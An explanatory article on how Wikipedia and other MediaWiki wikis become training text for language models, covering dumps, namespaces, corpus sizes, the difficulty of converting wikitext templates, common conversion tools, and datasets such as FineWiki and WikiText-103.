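# Wikipedia and other wikis as training text for language models

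## What wikis are and how their text reaches a language model

A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Ward Cunningham, an American programmer, put the first one online in 1995 and took its name from a Hawaiian word for "quick". Most wikis keep every earlier version of a page, so anyone who spots a bad edit can undo it. The largest is Wikipedia, a volunteer-written encyclopedia that Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in English on 15 January 2001. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit in San Francisco, has hosted it since 2003.

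Wikipedia also supplies training text for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Johnson and Lescak (2022) wrote in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that many large language models, "perhaps all" of them, had made extensive use of it. Smaller wikis also contribute text, but far less.

### Language editions and the software they share

Wikipedia had 348 active language editions in December 2026. Each is a separate wiki with its own articles and editors. Editors translate some articles from one edition to another, but no edition is simply a translation of the English one. Together the editions hold more than 68 million articles, about 7.3 million of them in English.

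The boundaries between Wikipedia's language editions depend partly on what editors and the Foundation have agreed. Portuguese has a single edition for Brazil and Portugal. Serbo-Croatian has its own edition, as do Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. The Chinese edition automatically converts its text between six standard written forms. Anyone who sorts training text by Wikipedia edition adopts these decisions, usually without noticing.

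All the editions run on MediaWiki, free software that first appeared in January 2002 and that the Foundation maintains. The Foundation's other wikis, such as the dictionary Wiktionary and the travel guide Wikivoyage, also use it, as do outside sites such as wikiHow and the fan-wiki host Fandom. Editors on these sites write in wikitext, a markup language that mixes prose with formatting symbols. Two square brackets on either side of a phrase turn it into a link, three apostrophes on either side make it bold, and rows of equals signs mark a heading. A name inside double braces calls a template, a reusable piece of wikitext that MediaWiki expands into text when it displays the page. The reader's browser receives only rendered HTML, the finished page with all templates expanded.

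Every page therefore exists in two forms, the source that editors change and the page that readers see, and someone collecting training text has to choose between them. The shared software makes collection easier because a program that can read the wikitext of one edition can read most of the others. But Johnson and Lescak list many add-ons, editing tools and automatic filters that differ between editions and affect the text, so the program cannot treat all editions alike.

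### Pretraining, tokens and corpora

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. Over a huge number of these steps, the model learns spelling, grammar and many facts. Almost any writing can be used because nobody has to label it first. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks.

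The pieces are tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Common English words tend to be one token, and rare or long words several. As a rule of thumb, an English token covers about four characters. The same content takes more tokens in many other languages.

A corpus is a body of text assembled for a purpose, here either the whole pretraining collection or one source within it. In *Wikimedia data for AI*, a review of datasets from the Foundation's projects, Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) argue that pretraining collections are most useful when they are large, diverse and of high quality, and they call Wikipedia's articles the prime example. This is the judgement of three specialists, two of them on the Foundation's staff, rather than a measurement.

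### What a dump contains

A dump is a complete downloadable copy of a wiki's pages, which the wiki's operator makes on a set schedule. The Wikimedia Foundation has published dumps since at least 2005, according to Johnson and colleagues, and for most of that time it did nothing to prepare them for language research. Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page now offers monthly snapshots of each public wiki's wikitext and accompanying data in XML, a format that puts every item between named tags. The schedule has changed over the years, and some guides still list two dumps a month, including NVIDIA's *Wikipedia*, which explains how to prepare this text with the chip maker's Curator software.

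The exported record for Debian's *Main Page* shows the layout. It comes from a small MediaWiki site that the Debian Linux project is trying out as a replacement for its current wiki. The record begins with the page's title, namespace number (0) and identifier. It then lists the revision's number (1344), the previous revision's number (1177), the time in February 2026, to the second, when the editor saved the revision, the editor's username, and the editor's comment explaining the change. The record ends with the text itself, 879 bytes of wikitext. Most of this information never reaches a model. NVIDIA's converter outputs the text, title, identifier, web address, language and source file name, with no field for the editor's name or comment.

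The namespace number shows what kind of page a record holds. MediaWiki sorts pages into namespaces to keep encyclopedia text separate from discussion and upkeep. Articles are in namespace 0, the main namespace. Content namespaces have even numbers, and their discussion pages have odd ones. On the site, a prefix in the title shows the namespace, such as "Talk:" for an article's discussion page, "User:" for an editor's personal page, or "Template:" for a template.

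A program that keeps every page in the main namespace, numbered 0, will keep redirects and disambiguation pages along with the articles. A redirect has no content of its own and only sends the reader from one title to another, for instance from an alternative spelling. A disambiguation page lists the subjects that share a name. To filter these out, the program has to recognise them by something other than the namespace number.

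Wikipedia's downloads differ in what they include. On a 2024 copy of its database download page, the recommended file contains the current version of each article and no talk or user pages. For English, that file was over 19 GB compressed and over 86 GB unpacked. A larger file adds the talk pages, and the complete history, with every revision of every page, takes up multiple terabytes. Rendered HTML is available separately through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, which also offers free accounts.

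### From dump to model

Wiki text reaches a language model in six steps. A developer copies a dump of a known date, then selects pages, normally the main namespace without its redirects. A converter turns the wikitext or HTML of each page into plain text. Filters remove leftover or unwanted text, such as nearly empty pages, pages in the wrong language and duplicates. The developer mixes the result with other sources (web pages, books, computer code) in chosen proportions, and finally trains the model on the mixture, often going through the Wikipedia part several times. NVIDIA's Curator software covers the first three steps. It finds the dump files for a given language and date, downloads them, splits the XML into articles and removes the markup. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells up-to-date data, advises that a dated snapshot is usually fine for pretraining, while products that answer users'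 questions need current text.

Johnson and Lescak found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article in the main namespace, "regardless of quality and subject". A three-line entry on a village is included alongside an article that editors have polished for years. People who build tests from Wikipedia, by contrast, often use only its best or most prominent articles. So when a developer describes Wikipedia as high-quality text, the description usually rests on Wikipedia's overall reputation, since nobody has picked out the good articles.

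In practice, the wiki text in a training set is largely Wikipedia articles. Johnson and colleagues looked for standard, ready-cleaned datasets and found them for Wikipedia's articles and for the transcribed books of Wikisource. They found only one-off collections by individual research teams for talk pages, and no ready-cleaned datasets for Wiktionary, Wikibooks, Wikivoyage or Wikiversity, although their dumps are free to download.

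Developers who leave out the Wikipedia dump may still train on Wikipedia text. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Johnson and Lescak note includes pages from Wikipedia. OpenAI excluded Wikipedia from WebText, the web collection used to train its model GPT-2, because the text already appeared in other datasets in use.

### The size of Wikipedia as a corpus

*FineWiki*, a cleaned collection that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025, is the most convenient measure of Wikipedia as a whole. Hugging Face built it from the rendered pages of August 2025, and it covers 325 languages, 61.6 million pages and 184.7 GB. English accounts for 6.6 million pages (11%) and 35.1 GB (19%). The live English edition is larger, partly because it has grown since and partly because Hugging Face removed disambiguation pages and very short entries.

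| Edition | Pages (millions) | Size (GB) | Average per page (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.6 | 35.1 | 5.3 |
| German | 2.7 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| French | 2.6 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 10.7 | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 1.4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Swedish | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Cebuano | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| All 325 | 61.6 | 184.7 | 3.0 |

The averages, calculated from the first two columns, show that page count is a poor guide to the amount of text. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has the second-largest number of pages but less text than Polish, because a program generated most of its entries. Byte counts overstate the amount of text in Russian and Japanese, whose scripts take two or three bytes per character where English takes one. Seven editions (English, German, French, Russian, Japanese, Spanish and Italian) hold just over half of the bytes, while the 295 smallest share 26.6 GB, an average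 of about 90 MB each.

Token counts can only be estimated roughly, because Hugging Face does not provide them and its records include the original wikitext alongside the clean text. At four bytes per token, the English part would be about 9 billion tokens and all 325 languages about 46 billion. Training sets for the largest models contain trillions of tokens. In a set of ten trillion, one copy of English Wikipedia would make up less than 0.1%, and one copy of every edition less than 0.5%. English Wikipedia supplied most of the training text for BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Wikipedia has kept growing since then, but training sets have grown much faster.

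### The rules behind the text

What sets this small share apart from ordinary web text is the set of rules under which people write it. Three of them, the core content policies, apply in all language editions:

- Neutral point of view: editors must represent fairly, and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a subject.
- Verifiability: a reader must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source.
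- No original research: editors may not add facts, ideas or conclusions that no reliable source has published.

A fourth rule, notability, determines which subjects get an article. In the English edition, a subject qualifies if reliable sources independent of it have covered it in some depth.

A statement can satisfy Wikipedia's verifiability rule without a citation. The no original research policy gives the example of "the capital of France is Paris", which needs no citation because a source plainly exists and nobody is likely to object. None of the rules is a test of truth. They tie an article to what reliable sources have published, so the article will normally share those sources' errors and omissions, which affects whom and what the encyclopedia covers.

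Wikipedia's language editions share the wording of their core policies but apply them differently. Johnson and Lescak report that editions differ considerably in what they accept as a reliable source, and therefore in which subjects count as notable and which viewpoints an article can carry. On most editions, an edit appears as soon as its author saves it, and other volunteers correct it later if they notice a fault. A dump copies whatever text is on the page when the dump is made, whether or not it meets the rules.

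The Wikipedia text that a model is trained on thus depends on decisions by volunteers, the Foundation and the developers who process the copies. This raises the questions of what the conversion from wiki page to plain text keeps and loses, what the licences allow developers to do with the text, and whose knowledge the text represents.

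## Converting wikitext into plain text, step by step

The converter's rules determine which words of an article a model can learn from. Converters can remove most markup without damaging the text, but much of the damage in Wikipedia training text comes from how they handle templates.

### What a page of wikitext contains

For bold text and headings, the converter only has to delete the apostrophes or equals signs and keep the words between them. In `[[Skerra Island|Skerra]]`, the part before the vertical bar is the linked page's title and the part after it is what readers see, so the converter keeps only "Skerra". A link without a bar shows the title itself. A link to another website has single brackets, with the address first and a label after it.

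Double brackets also insert an image and its caption when they start with "File:", and list the page under a subject when they start with "Category:". A converter that overlooks these prefixes prints file names and category names as if they were part of the text. The prefixes also vary by language. For example, the German edition uses "Datei:" where the English one uses "File:".

An editor writes a reference between two `<ref>` tags directly after the statement it supports, even in the middle of a sentence. MediaWiki shows a small number there and moves the source to a list at the foot of the page. In a table, a brace and a vertical bar mark the start, a bar and a hyphen start each row, and a bar and a brace mark the end. Formulas go between `<math>` tags in a notation based on LaTeX, the typesetting language that scientists use. An infobox, the panel of facts at the top right of many articles,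 is a template with a long list of named values, such as height, opening date and coordinates. In the wikitext it often fills dozens of lines before the article's opening sentence.

*DaMuEL* (2023), which presents a multilingual dataset for linking names in a text to encyclopedia entries, lists three reasons why wikitext is hard to process: it has no formal standard, some of the markup differs by language, and human editors make mistakes. For most computer languages, the program that reads the code stops at a missing bracket. In *Attempting to parse wikitext*, Legoktm and Σ (2014) interviewed Ben Kurtovic, an American programmer whose wikitext parser is now in wide use. He explained that MediaWiki treats every possible string of wikitext as valid and always displays something. A converter therefore cannot reject a faulty page and has to guess what MediaWiki would have displayed.

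### Why templates are the hard part

Wikitext contains the words that readers see in links and bold text, but often not the words that a template displays. An article on a lighthouse may give its height as `{{convert|42|m|ft}}`, which contains neither the word "metres" nor the height in feet. Göpfert, Kuckertz and colleagues (2025), in *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements*, compare a template to a function call in programming, since the editor supplies arguments, separated by vertical bars, and gets a result back.

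The instructions for producing that result are stored on another page, which has its own record in the dump. The simplest are fixed text with gaps for the arguments. Many templates, including the unit converter, pass their arguments to a module, a small program in the language Lua that editors keep on yet another page. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a copy of the converter's module on its own wiki, and the opening comment gives an example in which 123 pounds becomes "123 pounds (56 kg)". To produce this, the module must have the ratio between the units, round the result sensibly and select which unit to spell out. It can also print numbers in the digits of the local language.

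Other templates depend on information that changes. Some fetch a figure, such as a town's population, from Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's database of facts. Göpfert and colleagues left such templates out of their work. Others print the current month. The same article can therefore produce different text on different days even if nobody has edited it.

The number of templates also makes conversion difficult. The English edition had 634,755 templates in November 2018, according to Spencer Kelly, who writes a free wikitext parser. Each language edition has its own templates with their own names, so rules written for English are of little use for French. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles in many languages and the sources they cite, still had trouble extracting citations in languages with their own families of citation templates.

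The worst problem for a parser is that a template need not produce a complete piece of markup. In *Limitations*, part of the documentation for his parser mwparserfromhell, Kurtovic gives the example of a template named "End-bold" that contains only the tag that ends bold text. MediaWiki expands the template and ends the bold there, but a program that reads only the article misses the tag, so the bold seems to continue down the page. Tables cause the same trouble on a larger scale, since one template may open a table and another supply a single row. Wikimedia documents two such cases that cause problems even for its own parser, Parsoid, which has far better access to the templates than any outside tool.

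According to wikrs's developer, whose tool is a 2026 wikitext converter written in Rust, parsing a page and expanding its templates depend on each other. Parsing the page before expanding the templates leads to misreading its structure, but expanding them first requires knowing where each template begins and ends, which already takes some parsing. The only complete description of how the two steps fit together is MediaWiki's own code, which is about 6,200 lines long.

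The sure way to expand templates is therefore to run MediaWiki. *DBpedia NIF* (2018), a corpus drawn from Wikipedia's articles, found no outside tool that implemented every template and Lua script, so it used MediaWiki to process each article. This requires installing MediaWiki itself along with a copy of the wiki's templates. Researchers who wanted to avoid that sent their requests to Wikipedia's live servers, which took many hours for the English edition. They also asked for ready-made dumps of the finished pages on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker. A Python package on GitHub instead collects the templates and Lua modules from the dump and runs them itself. The developer of wikrs estimates that expanding templates would make the program about a hundred times slower, and so chose to delete them.

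### One example, three results

Two invented sentences show what is at stake. They contain a link, a footnote and a unit conversion:

```
'''Orrin Light''' is a lighthouse on [[Skerra Island|Skerra]].<ref>Harbour Board, 1931.</ref> Its tower is {{convert|42|m|ft}} tall.
```

Reasonable converters all remove the apostrophes, reduce the link to "Skerra" and delete the footnote. They differ only in how they handle the template.

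| What the converter does with the template | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Deletes it | Orrin Light is a lighthouse on Skerra. Its tower is tall. |
| Keeps its arguments as raw text | Orrin Light is a lighthouse on Skerra. Its tower is 42 m ft tall. |
| Expands it fully | Orrin Light is a lighthouse on Skerra. Its tower is 42 metres (138 ft) tall. |

Deleting a template that contains a height removes the number but leaves a sentence that reads well, so no later filter would catch the error. Keeping the template's raw arguments preserves the number but teaches the model a phrase that no one writes. The result is worse when the arguments include display settings, because text like "abbr=on" then appears in the prose. Only fully expanding the template produces the sentence that readers of the site see.

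Removing templates often leaves visible gaps in real articles. The dataset wikimedia/wikipedia, a widely available cleaned copy of Wikipedia, was released without any templates, and a French user reported the consequences in a Hugging Face discussion, *Missing important parts of text (at least in 20231101.fr)*. French editors write centuries with a template, so `{{s-|XV}}` appears as "XVe siècle" (fifteenth century). In the dataset's article on Saint Valentine's Day, a sentence therefore began "Au début du , Charles d'Orléans" ("At the beginning of the , Charles d'Orléans"). Later in the article, a template asking for a citation enclosed a whole clause about the custom's revival in the nineteenth century. The clause was removed with the template, so the sentence ended at the word "and". In an English example from the same discussion, a sentence that should give a cabbage's weight as between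 500 and 1,000 grams breaks off after "between".

The dataset's maintainers knew of the problem. One contributor from the Wikimedia Foundation, who had proposed many of the cleaning rules, defended deleting templates as the better of two imperfect choices. Most templates contain only infobox values, citations and warnings about the state of the article, rather than ordinary sentences. Someone who wants clean training text may prefer losing some useful text to keeping odd fragments. The French user replied that, in French at least, the rule removed too many dates, numbers and quantities for a knowledge source.

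When the makers of a corpus delete templates, they also delete every quantity written with Wikipedia's unit-converter template. Göpfert and colleagues searched the English and Simple English editions, as of 2022, for that template alone and collected more than 1.2 million quantities. The true total is higher, because they discarded every sentence that contained another number outside the template.

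The discussion also produced two proposals for keeping the useful templates. The first is a list of approved templates covering measurements, dates and foreign words, but someone would have to write and maintain it for every language. The second needs no list. It keeps a template when there is ordinary text next to it on the same line, assuming that the template then supplies part of a sentence. The converter would still have to work out what the template would have printed. For the French centuries, keeping the argument gives only "XIX", without the word for century.

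Göpfert and colleagues solved the problem for a single template, the unit converter. They extracted its Lua program from MediaWiki and called it directly from Python, but still had to remove empty brackets and doubled units such as "3.1 metres metres" from the output. Their dataset was meant for training programs to spot measurements, so they deliberately varied the output, giving the original unit 47.5% of the time, the converted unit 47.5% of the time, and both 5% of the time.

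### A complete pipeline, from dump to text

Most corpus builders describe their conversion in a sentence or two, but Škorić and Palma (2026) explain each stage of theirs in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora*. They used the 1 April 2026 dumps for seven languages (Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian, Slovenian, Macedonian, Bulgarian and Serbo-Croatian). Besides Wikipedia, they included Wikisource, Wikibooks, Wikinews and Wikiquote wherever a language had them.

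The program first reads through the dump and keeps pages in the main namespace, leaving out redirects and administrative pages. It takes the title, identifier and text from each remaining page, then discards pages of fewer than 80 characters.

The next step is a pass with regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "two opening braces, then anything up to two closing braces". These patterns are fast but unreliable when one template sits inside another. Škorić and Palma use them to remove templates, references to media and structural tags, so that the slower program that follows has less text to process, but they do not list the patterns. This pass must leave some templates in place, because a later step sorts through them.

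The pipeline then uses mwparserfromhell, Kurtovic's parser, to turn the text into a tree. Each link, template, comment or table becomes a node, and a template inside another template becomes a node inside the outer template's node. The pipeline can then retrieve all links or all templates without searching for brackets.

The program first finds the links that begin with the category prefix, stores the category names in a separate list ("Category:History" becomes "History") and deletes the links from the text. Škorić and Palma later use this list to compare articles on the same subject and remove near-identical ones.

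After deleting comments and leftover placeholders for arguments, the program processes the templates, longest first. It checks each against a list of templates to keep and discards any that are not on it. Škorić and Palma name two entries, ppoem, which sets out a poem, and cquote, which sets off a quotation. Both take real prose as their arguments, so joining the arguments gives readable text. Finally, the program finds any remaining double braces, matches each opening pair with its closing pair, and deletes what lies between them. The height of the lighthouse would be lost here unless the list also includes a unit converter.

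Links to images and files go entirely, captions included. For other links the program keeps the visible text, as in the Skerra example.

Tables take more work. The program adds a closing mark where an editor has forgotten one, which mostly happens when a table ends a section. It handles the innermost tables first, goes through each table row by row, cleans the cells and joins their contents into running text. If the parser fails to recognise a table, a search pattern finds it by its opening and closing marks. Škorić and Palma consider that flattening keeps most of the information, but it loses the columns, so in a table of rivers a reader has to work out from the order of the numbers which is the length and which is the flow. *MegaWika 2* avoids this loss by storing the raw wikitext of tables and infoboxes next to the cleaned text.

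The program then drops empty sections and any headed "References", "Gallery" and "External links", along with their equivalents in each language. It numbers the remaining headings 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on, so a model trained on the corpus will see heading numbers that the articles' editors never typed.

For Wikiquote, the program instead keeps only sections with headings such as "quotes", "sourced" or "attributed". This seems to have been too strict for some languages. Serbian Wikiquote yielded about a million words from 6,049 pages, or roughly 170 a page. Bulgarian Wikiquote yielded 7,360 words from 4,756 pages, and Croatian yielded 5,001 from 2,328, or about two words a page each. Škorić and Palma call the Croatian contribution marginal but do not explain it. Most likely, editors there organise their pages under other headings or none.

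The last stage deals with tags that look like HTML. The treatment depends on the tag:

| Tags | Treatment |
|---|---|
| noinclude, ref, gallery, timeline | Delete the tag and everything inside it |
| math, code, syntaxhighlight, b, sup, sub | Keep the tag and its contents |
| All others | Delete the tag, keep the contents |

Formulas enter the corpus in LaTeX-like notation with their tags, and "m²" keeps its superscript tags. The program then removes links to other language editions, broken remains of templates, and codes such as the one that places a table of contents. It runs the parser again to catch what earlier steps missed and makes the spaces and line breaks consistent.

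The conversion removed nearly a third of the pages in the seven Wikipedias. Škorić and Palma began with about 2.17 million and had 1.47 million left when they started to look for near-identical articles. They do not say why so many were lost. A plausible cause is that many short pages consist of little besides an infobox, a table and a reference list, and drop below 80 characters once the program has removed these.

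### Four common tools and where they fail

Few developers write a converter from nothing. Most build on one of a handful of free programs, which their makers designed for different purposes.

| Tool | Language | Main purpose | Treatment of templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiExtractor | Python | Plain text from a whole dump | Expands some, loses others |
| mwparserfromhell | Python | Letting bots read and edit wikitext | Finds them, cannot expand them |
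| WikiCorpus, part of gensim | Python | Word counts for topic analysis | Deletes them |
| wtf_wikipedia | JavaScript | Text and data from articles | Expands those it has a rule for, deletes the rest |

WikiExtractor, by Giuseppe Attardi of the University of Pisa, uses search patterns and rules of thumb. It reads the dump once to collect all template definitions and again to extract the articles and fill in their templates. Users can turn off template expansion to save time. WikiExtractor only partly supports Lua. In February 2016, Attardi wrote a replacement by hand for the Lua program behind one template, "If empty", but rewriting modules this way could never keep up with the number that editors write.

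WikiExtractor drops templates it cannot expand. *Acquiring and Processing Chinese Wikipedia Corpus* reports that the word for mathematics was followed by "(; )" in the output, because the brackets had contained only templates. WikiExtractor can also drop lists. A GitHub user found that its output for the article on diffraction was missing three bullet points about how diffraction patterns behave. Attardi had added an option to keep lists in 2016, but users have to know it exists. The wikrs developer, who has an interest in the comparison, says that WikiExtractor loses such material without warning, and the diffraction case supports this.

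*mwparserfromhell* (Kurtovic, 2025) follows a different principle because it is meant for programs that edit wikis, such as a bot that adds the date to every "citation needed" mark. Such a bot must turn the parse tree back into exactly the same wikitext, so the parser preserves everything and interprets little. It can read a template's name and arguments but has no information about the template's contents. It does not recognise file links with a local prefix such as "Datei:" and treats them as ordinary links. When bold or italic marks start inside a template and end outside it, the parser treats either the template or the formatting as plain text.

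Anyone who uses mwparserfromhell to produce plain text has to decide how to handle elements such as templates and tables. *DaMuEL* ignored templates and removed lists, tables and images, and noted that this probably lost units of measurement. *TempEL* (2023), a dataset that tracks how Wikipedia's entries change over the years, sent the difficult templates to MediaWiki first and used mwparserfromhell only for the rest. In its example, MediaWiki returned "1.5 in" for a template converting 37 millimetres.

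WikiCorpus is the least suitable of the four for language models, although Škorić and Palma count it among the widely adopted solutions. It belongs to gensim, a Python library for finding the topics in a collection of documents, a task in which word order and punctuation hardly matter. Gensim's documentation describes functions that delete templates and replace images with their captions. The output is a list of words. According to an answer to OultimoCoder's question *what text processing does wikicorpus perform in gensim*, the program converts the text to lower case and drops words that start with a digit. Tessl's reference page on the library, *corpus management*, gives default settings that also exclude words of one letter or more than fifteen, and articles of fewer than fifty words.

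Within a longer article, the lighthouse sentences would therefore come out as "orrin light is lighthouse on skerra its tower is tall". The number 42 would be missing even if the template were expanded. A model trained on such text would not learn to write full stops.

Kelly's *wtf_wikipedia* has rules for many templates, including the unit converter. It turns `{{convert|37|ft}}` into "37ft", whereas MediaWiki would also give the measurement in metres. It prints nothing for templates without a rule, but users can add rules. It returns no text for tables or references, and Kelly warns that it does not keep the parts of a page in perfect order.

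The developer of wikrs has published one of the few measurements of how much text these decisions remove. The program deletes templates, keeps the surrounding prose and reports each deletion. Run on all 7.19 million articles of the English Wikipedia in 2026, it left no stray markup in 98% of them. A second test measured how much text was missing by comparing the output for 18 articles of the highest grade with the pages that Parsoid renders. Of the words that wikrs produced, 99.7% also appeared in the rendered article, but they made up only about half of that article's text. The developer attributes the missing half mostly to templates. Some of it is no loss for a language model, since templates also generate infoboxes and, in the best articles, very long lists of references. The sample was small and all the articles were unusually elaborate, so the figure can't be generalized to all of Wikipedia,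 but it shows that converted text can look clean even when half of the page is missing.

### Section order and formulas in the Common Pile

The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text for training language models, is an example of how developers work around a tool's faults. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used the March 2025 dumps of the Wikimedia Foundation's English-language wikis. They took the latest version of each page, including talk pages, and converted the wikitext with wtf_wikipedia.

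A bug in the program put sections in the wrong order. Kandpal and colleagues fixed this by making small changes to the formatting of the wikitext before the program read it. Section order matters more for training a language model than for most other uses of the text, such as counting words, because a model learns to predict each piece of text from what comes before it. Without the fix, the model would have learned from articles that jump from a person's death back to their childhood.

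They also used their own code, rather than the tool, to convert the wikitext formulas into ordinary LaTeX before parsing. The order matters because the last step uses search patterns to delete all remaining HTML tags, which would have removed the marking from any formula that still depended on them. Scientific papers also write mathematics in LaTeX, so the notation is the same in both kinds of training text. By contrast, Hugging Face points out that the wikimedia/wikipedia dataset contains no formulas or tables.

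Kandpal and colleagues do not mention handling tables separately. Since wtf_wikipedia returns no text for tables, the Common Pile's encyclopedia articles are probably missing them. The researchers ran the same conversion on the many MediaWiki wikis outside the Wikimedia Foundation. Editors there have invented their own templates, so a tool that prints nothing for an unknown template will leave more gaps than it does on Wikipedia.

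### WikiText-103

WikiText-103, an older dataset, shows how much conversion can change the text. Stephen Merity and three colleagues released it in 2016 to test how well language models predict the words of articles they had not seen in training. Unlike nearly all later Wikipedia datasets, it contains only "Good" and "Featured" articles, the two grades that Wikipedia's editors award after a review. Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* lists 28,475 articles for training, with 103 million tokens, and another 60 each for tuning and for the final test.

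The models of the time worked with whole words from a fixed list, so WikiText split its text into units that fitted such a list. Commas, full stops and brackets had spaces around them. Hyphens and decimal points inside a word or number had an at sign on either side, so "one-dollar piece" became "one @-@ dollar piece" and "2.9 in" became "2 @.@ 9 in". Headings kept their equals signs, with spaces between them. The list for WikiText-103 had 267,735 entries, and the main version replaced any word not on it with a placeholder for unknown words. A model trained on this version learned to write in this format, including the at signs in numbers.

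The published samples include measurements with their conversions, so the articles kept their quantities, unlike those in wikimedia/wikipedia. The older text is more complete in that respect but much less natural to read.

Modern models split rare words into smaller pieces and need neither the placeholder nor the at signs, and 103 million tokens is only a small fraction of the English edition. Developers now train on cleaned copies of whole editions. The 2023 wikimedia/wikipedia dataset took over that role, and its 2025 successor, FineWiki, avoids the template problem by starting from rendered HTML.

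## Starting from rendered pages, and what conversion loses

In rendered HTML, MediaWiki has already expanded every template, so a developer doesn't have to guess what a template would have printed. In the lighthouse example, the sentence about the tower already includes the height in metres and feet. The developer still has to find the article within the HTML and remove everything else.

HTML marks up words with tags in angle brackets. Unlike wikitext, it follows a published standard, so a parser can reliably turn a page into a tree in which a table contains its rows and each row contains its cells. The converter deletes branches that are not part of the article, such as the table of contents. It writes out the rest as text, usually in Markdown, which marks headings with hash signs and separates table cells with vertical bars.

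### What else is in the HTML

Rendered pages are bulky. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Structured Contents Initiative* compares the wikitext and HTML of the English Wikipedia article on Josephine Baker. The name "Folies Bergère" takes 40 characters in the wikitext, including a template that marks it as French, and about 500 in the HTML. The HTML tags around the name contain the link's address, the template's name and original arguments, a styling instruction, and a category for articles that contain French text. A converter can easily discard all this, but it has to download and read it first.

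The article is generally a small part of a web page's HTML. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dripper*, measured about 7,800 pages and found an average of 44,590 tokens in the raw HTML and about 2,300 in the text worth keeping. That text may be a larger share of Wikipedia's pages, which have no advertisements.

The HTML contains some text that readers never see, such as the one-line description at the top of Baker's page, which a style instruction hides. A program that merely deletes tags would print that description above the article and leave footnote numbers such as "[4]" in the middle of sentences. Navigation boxes, the panels of related links at the foot of many articles, are a bigger problem. A box listing every town in a district appears on each town's page, so the training text would repeat the same list dozens of times. To remove these boxes, a converter relies on the labels that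 templates attach to them, and those labels differ between language editions.

HTML is also harder to obtain than wikitext. The Wikimedia Foundation used to host public copies of Wikimedia Enterprise's HTML files, but staff drafted a notice on Wikimedia Phabricator that this experiment had ended on 24 March 2025. Old files remain in an archive, and newer ones require an account.

The files have also had faults. When Wikimedia Germany, the German association that supports Wikipedia, processed them to count footnotes and maps on about 700 wikis, many files broke off early, some pages appeared more than once, and the wikitext and HTML in a single record sometimes came from different versions of the article. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make Enterprise HTML Dumps available in hadoop* is a request to load the files into a system that spreads work over many machines, because parsing a whole dump takes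 a great deal of computing time.

### Rebuilding old pages with WikiHist.html

Converting the wikitext of one copy of English Wikipedia from an old dump through Wikipedia's servers takes about five days. The servers use the current version of every template, so an article from 2008 may come back with text that its readers in 2008 never saw.

Mitrevski, Piccardi and West (2020), in *WikiHist.html*, solved both problems for the entire history of the English edition from January 2001 to March 2019, which included 580 million revisions of 5.8 million articles. They ran MediaWiki on their own machines and changed how it looks up templates. The full dump contains every saved version of each template and Lua module, with its date. When the parser requested a template, their code returned the most recent version older than the article revision. For example, if editors changed a template in March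 and September 2008, an article revision saved that June would get the March version. The researchers also had to turn off MediaWiki's caching, which stores results for reuse.

MediaWiki had also changed over those eighteen years. The team compared Internet Archive captures of the same article revisions from before and after software updates and saw no noticeable differences, so they used one version throughout. Four servers with 48 cores each converted nearly 1 TB of compressed wikitext into about 7 TB of compressed HTML in 42 days, at a cost of 1,462 Swiss francs.

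Deleted templates could not be recovered, because deleting a page removes its history from the dumps. Where an old article called a deleted template, the raw wikitext stayed in the output, and a deleted Lua module left an error message. If editors had deleted a template and later created another with the same name, the code used the oldest surviving version. The loss of one module, HtmlBuilder, which had inserted links automatically, caused a dip in the number of links for 2014 and 2015. Anyone who trains on old revisions will need to filter out the leftover wikitext and error messages.

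Mitrevski and colleagues then counted the links from one article to another. On 1 January 2019 the HTML contained 475 million of them, and only 171 million (36%) were also in the wikitext. Of the 18 million links that people clicked more than ten times that month, only 7.2% were missing from the wikitext. But when the researchers ranked the links in each article by clicks, those missing links ranked about as high as the others.

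The researchers found that most of the missing links came from infoboxes and from collections of related links at the foot of the page, which a corpus builder would delete anyway, so the missing links don't show that wikitext lacks over half of Wikipedia's prose. Mitrevski and colleagues gave language-model training as a case where wikitext may be acceptable, since it needs only a large and representative body of text. But the French centuries and cabbage weights missing from the 2023 wikimedia/wikipedia dataset count against this, because representative text does not normally have its numbers missing.

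### How Hugging Face built FineWiki

Guilherme Penedo of Hugging Face released FineWiki in October 2025 as a replacement for that dataset. He took the HTML of main-namespace pages from Wikimedia Enterprise's snapshots and parsed it with a heavily adapted version of mwparserfromhtml, a Python library for reading the HTML of wiki pages.

The program first discards redirects and disambiguation pages. It identifies them by markers in the page and by the article's Wikidata entry, so it does not have to rely on titles. Next it removes the table of contents, navigation boxes, warning boxes, category lists and the strip of library catalogue numbers at the end of many biographies. It finds and removes reference sections using a list of headings in each language and the page's structure, since a list of sources looks much the same in the HTML whatever its heading. It also removes most "See also" and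 "External links" sections.

Headings, lists, code blocks, tables and formulas stay in the text, and a flag marks every page that contains mathematics. Penedo kept the tables because he thinks they hold much of Wikipedia's knowledge. Nobody has measured how much, but an article on an election or a sports season would be nearly empty without its tables.

Infoboxes are stored in a separate field as lists of names and values. A developer who gives a model only the article text therefore leaves them out, as the 2023 dataset did, and loses any facts that the prose doesn't repeat. Hugging Face had search applications in mind, where a program can look up a value directly. For pretraining, someone would first have to turn the pairs into text, and there is no agreed way to do so.

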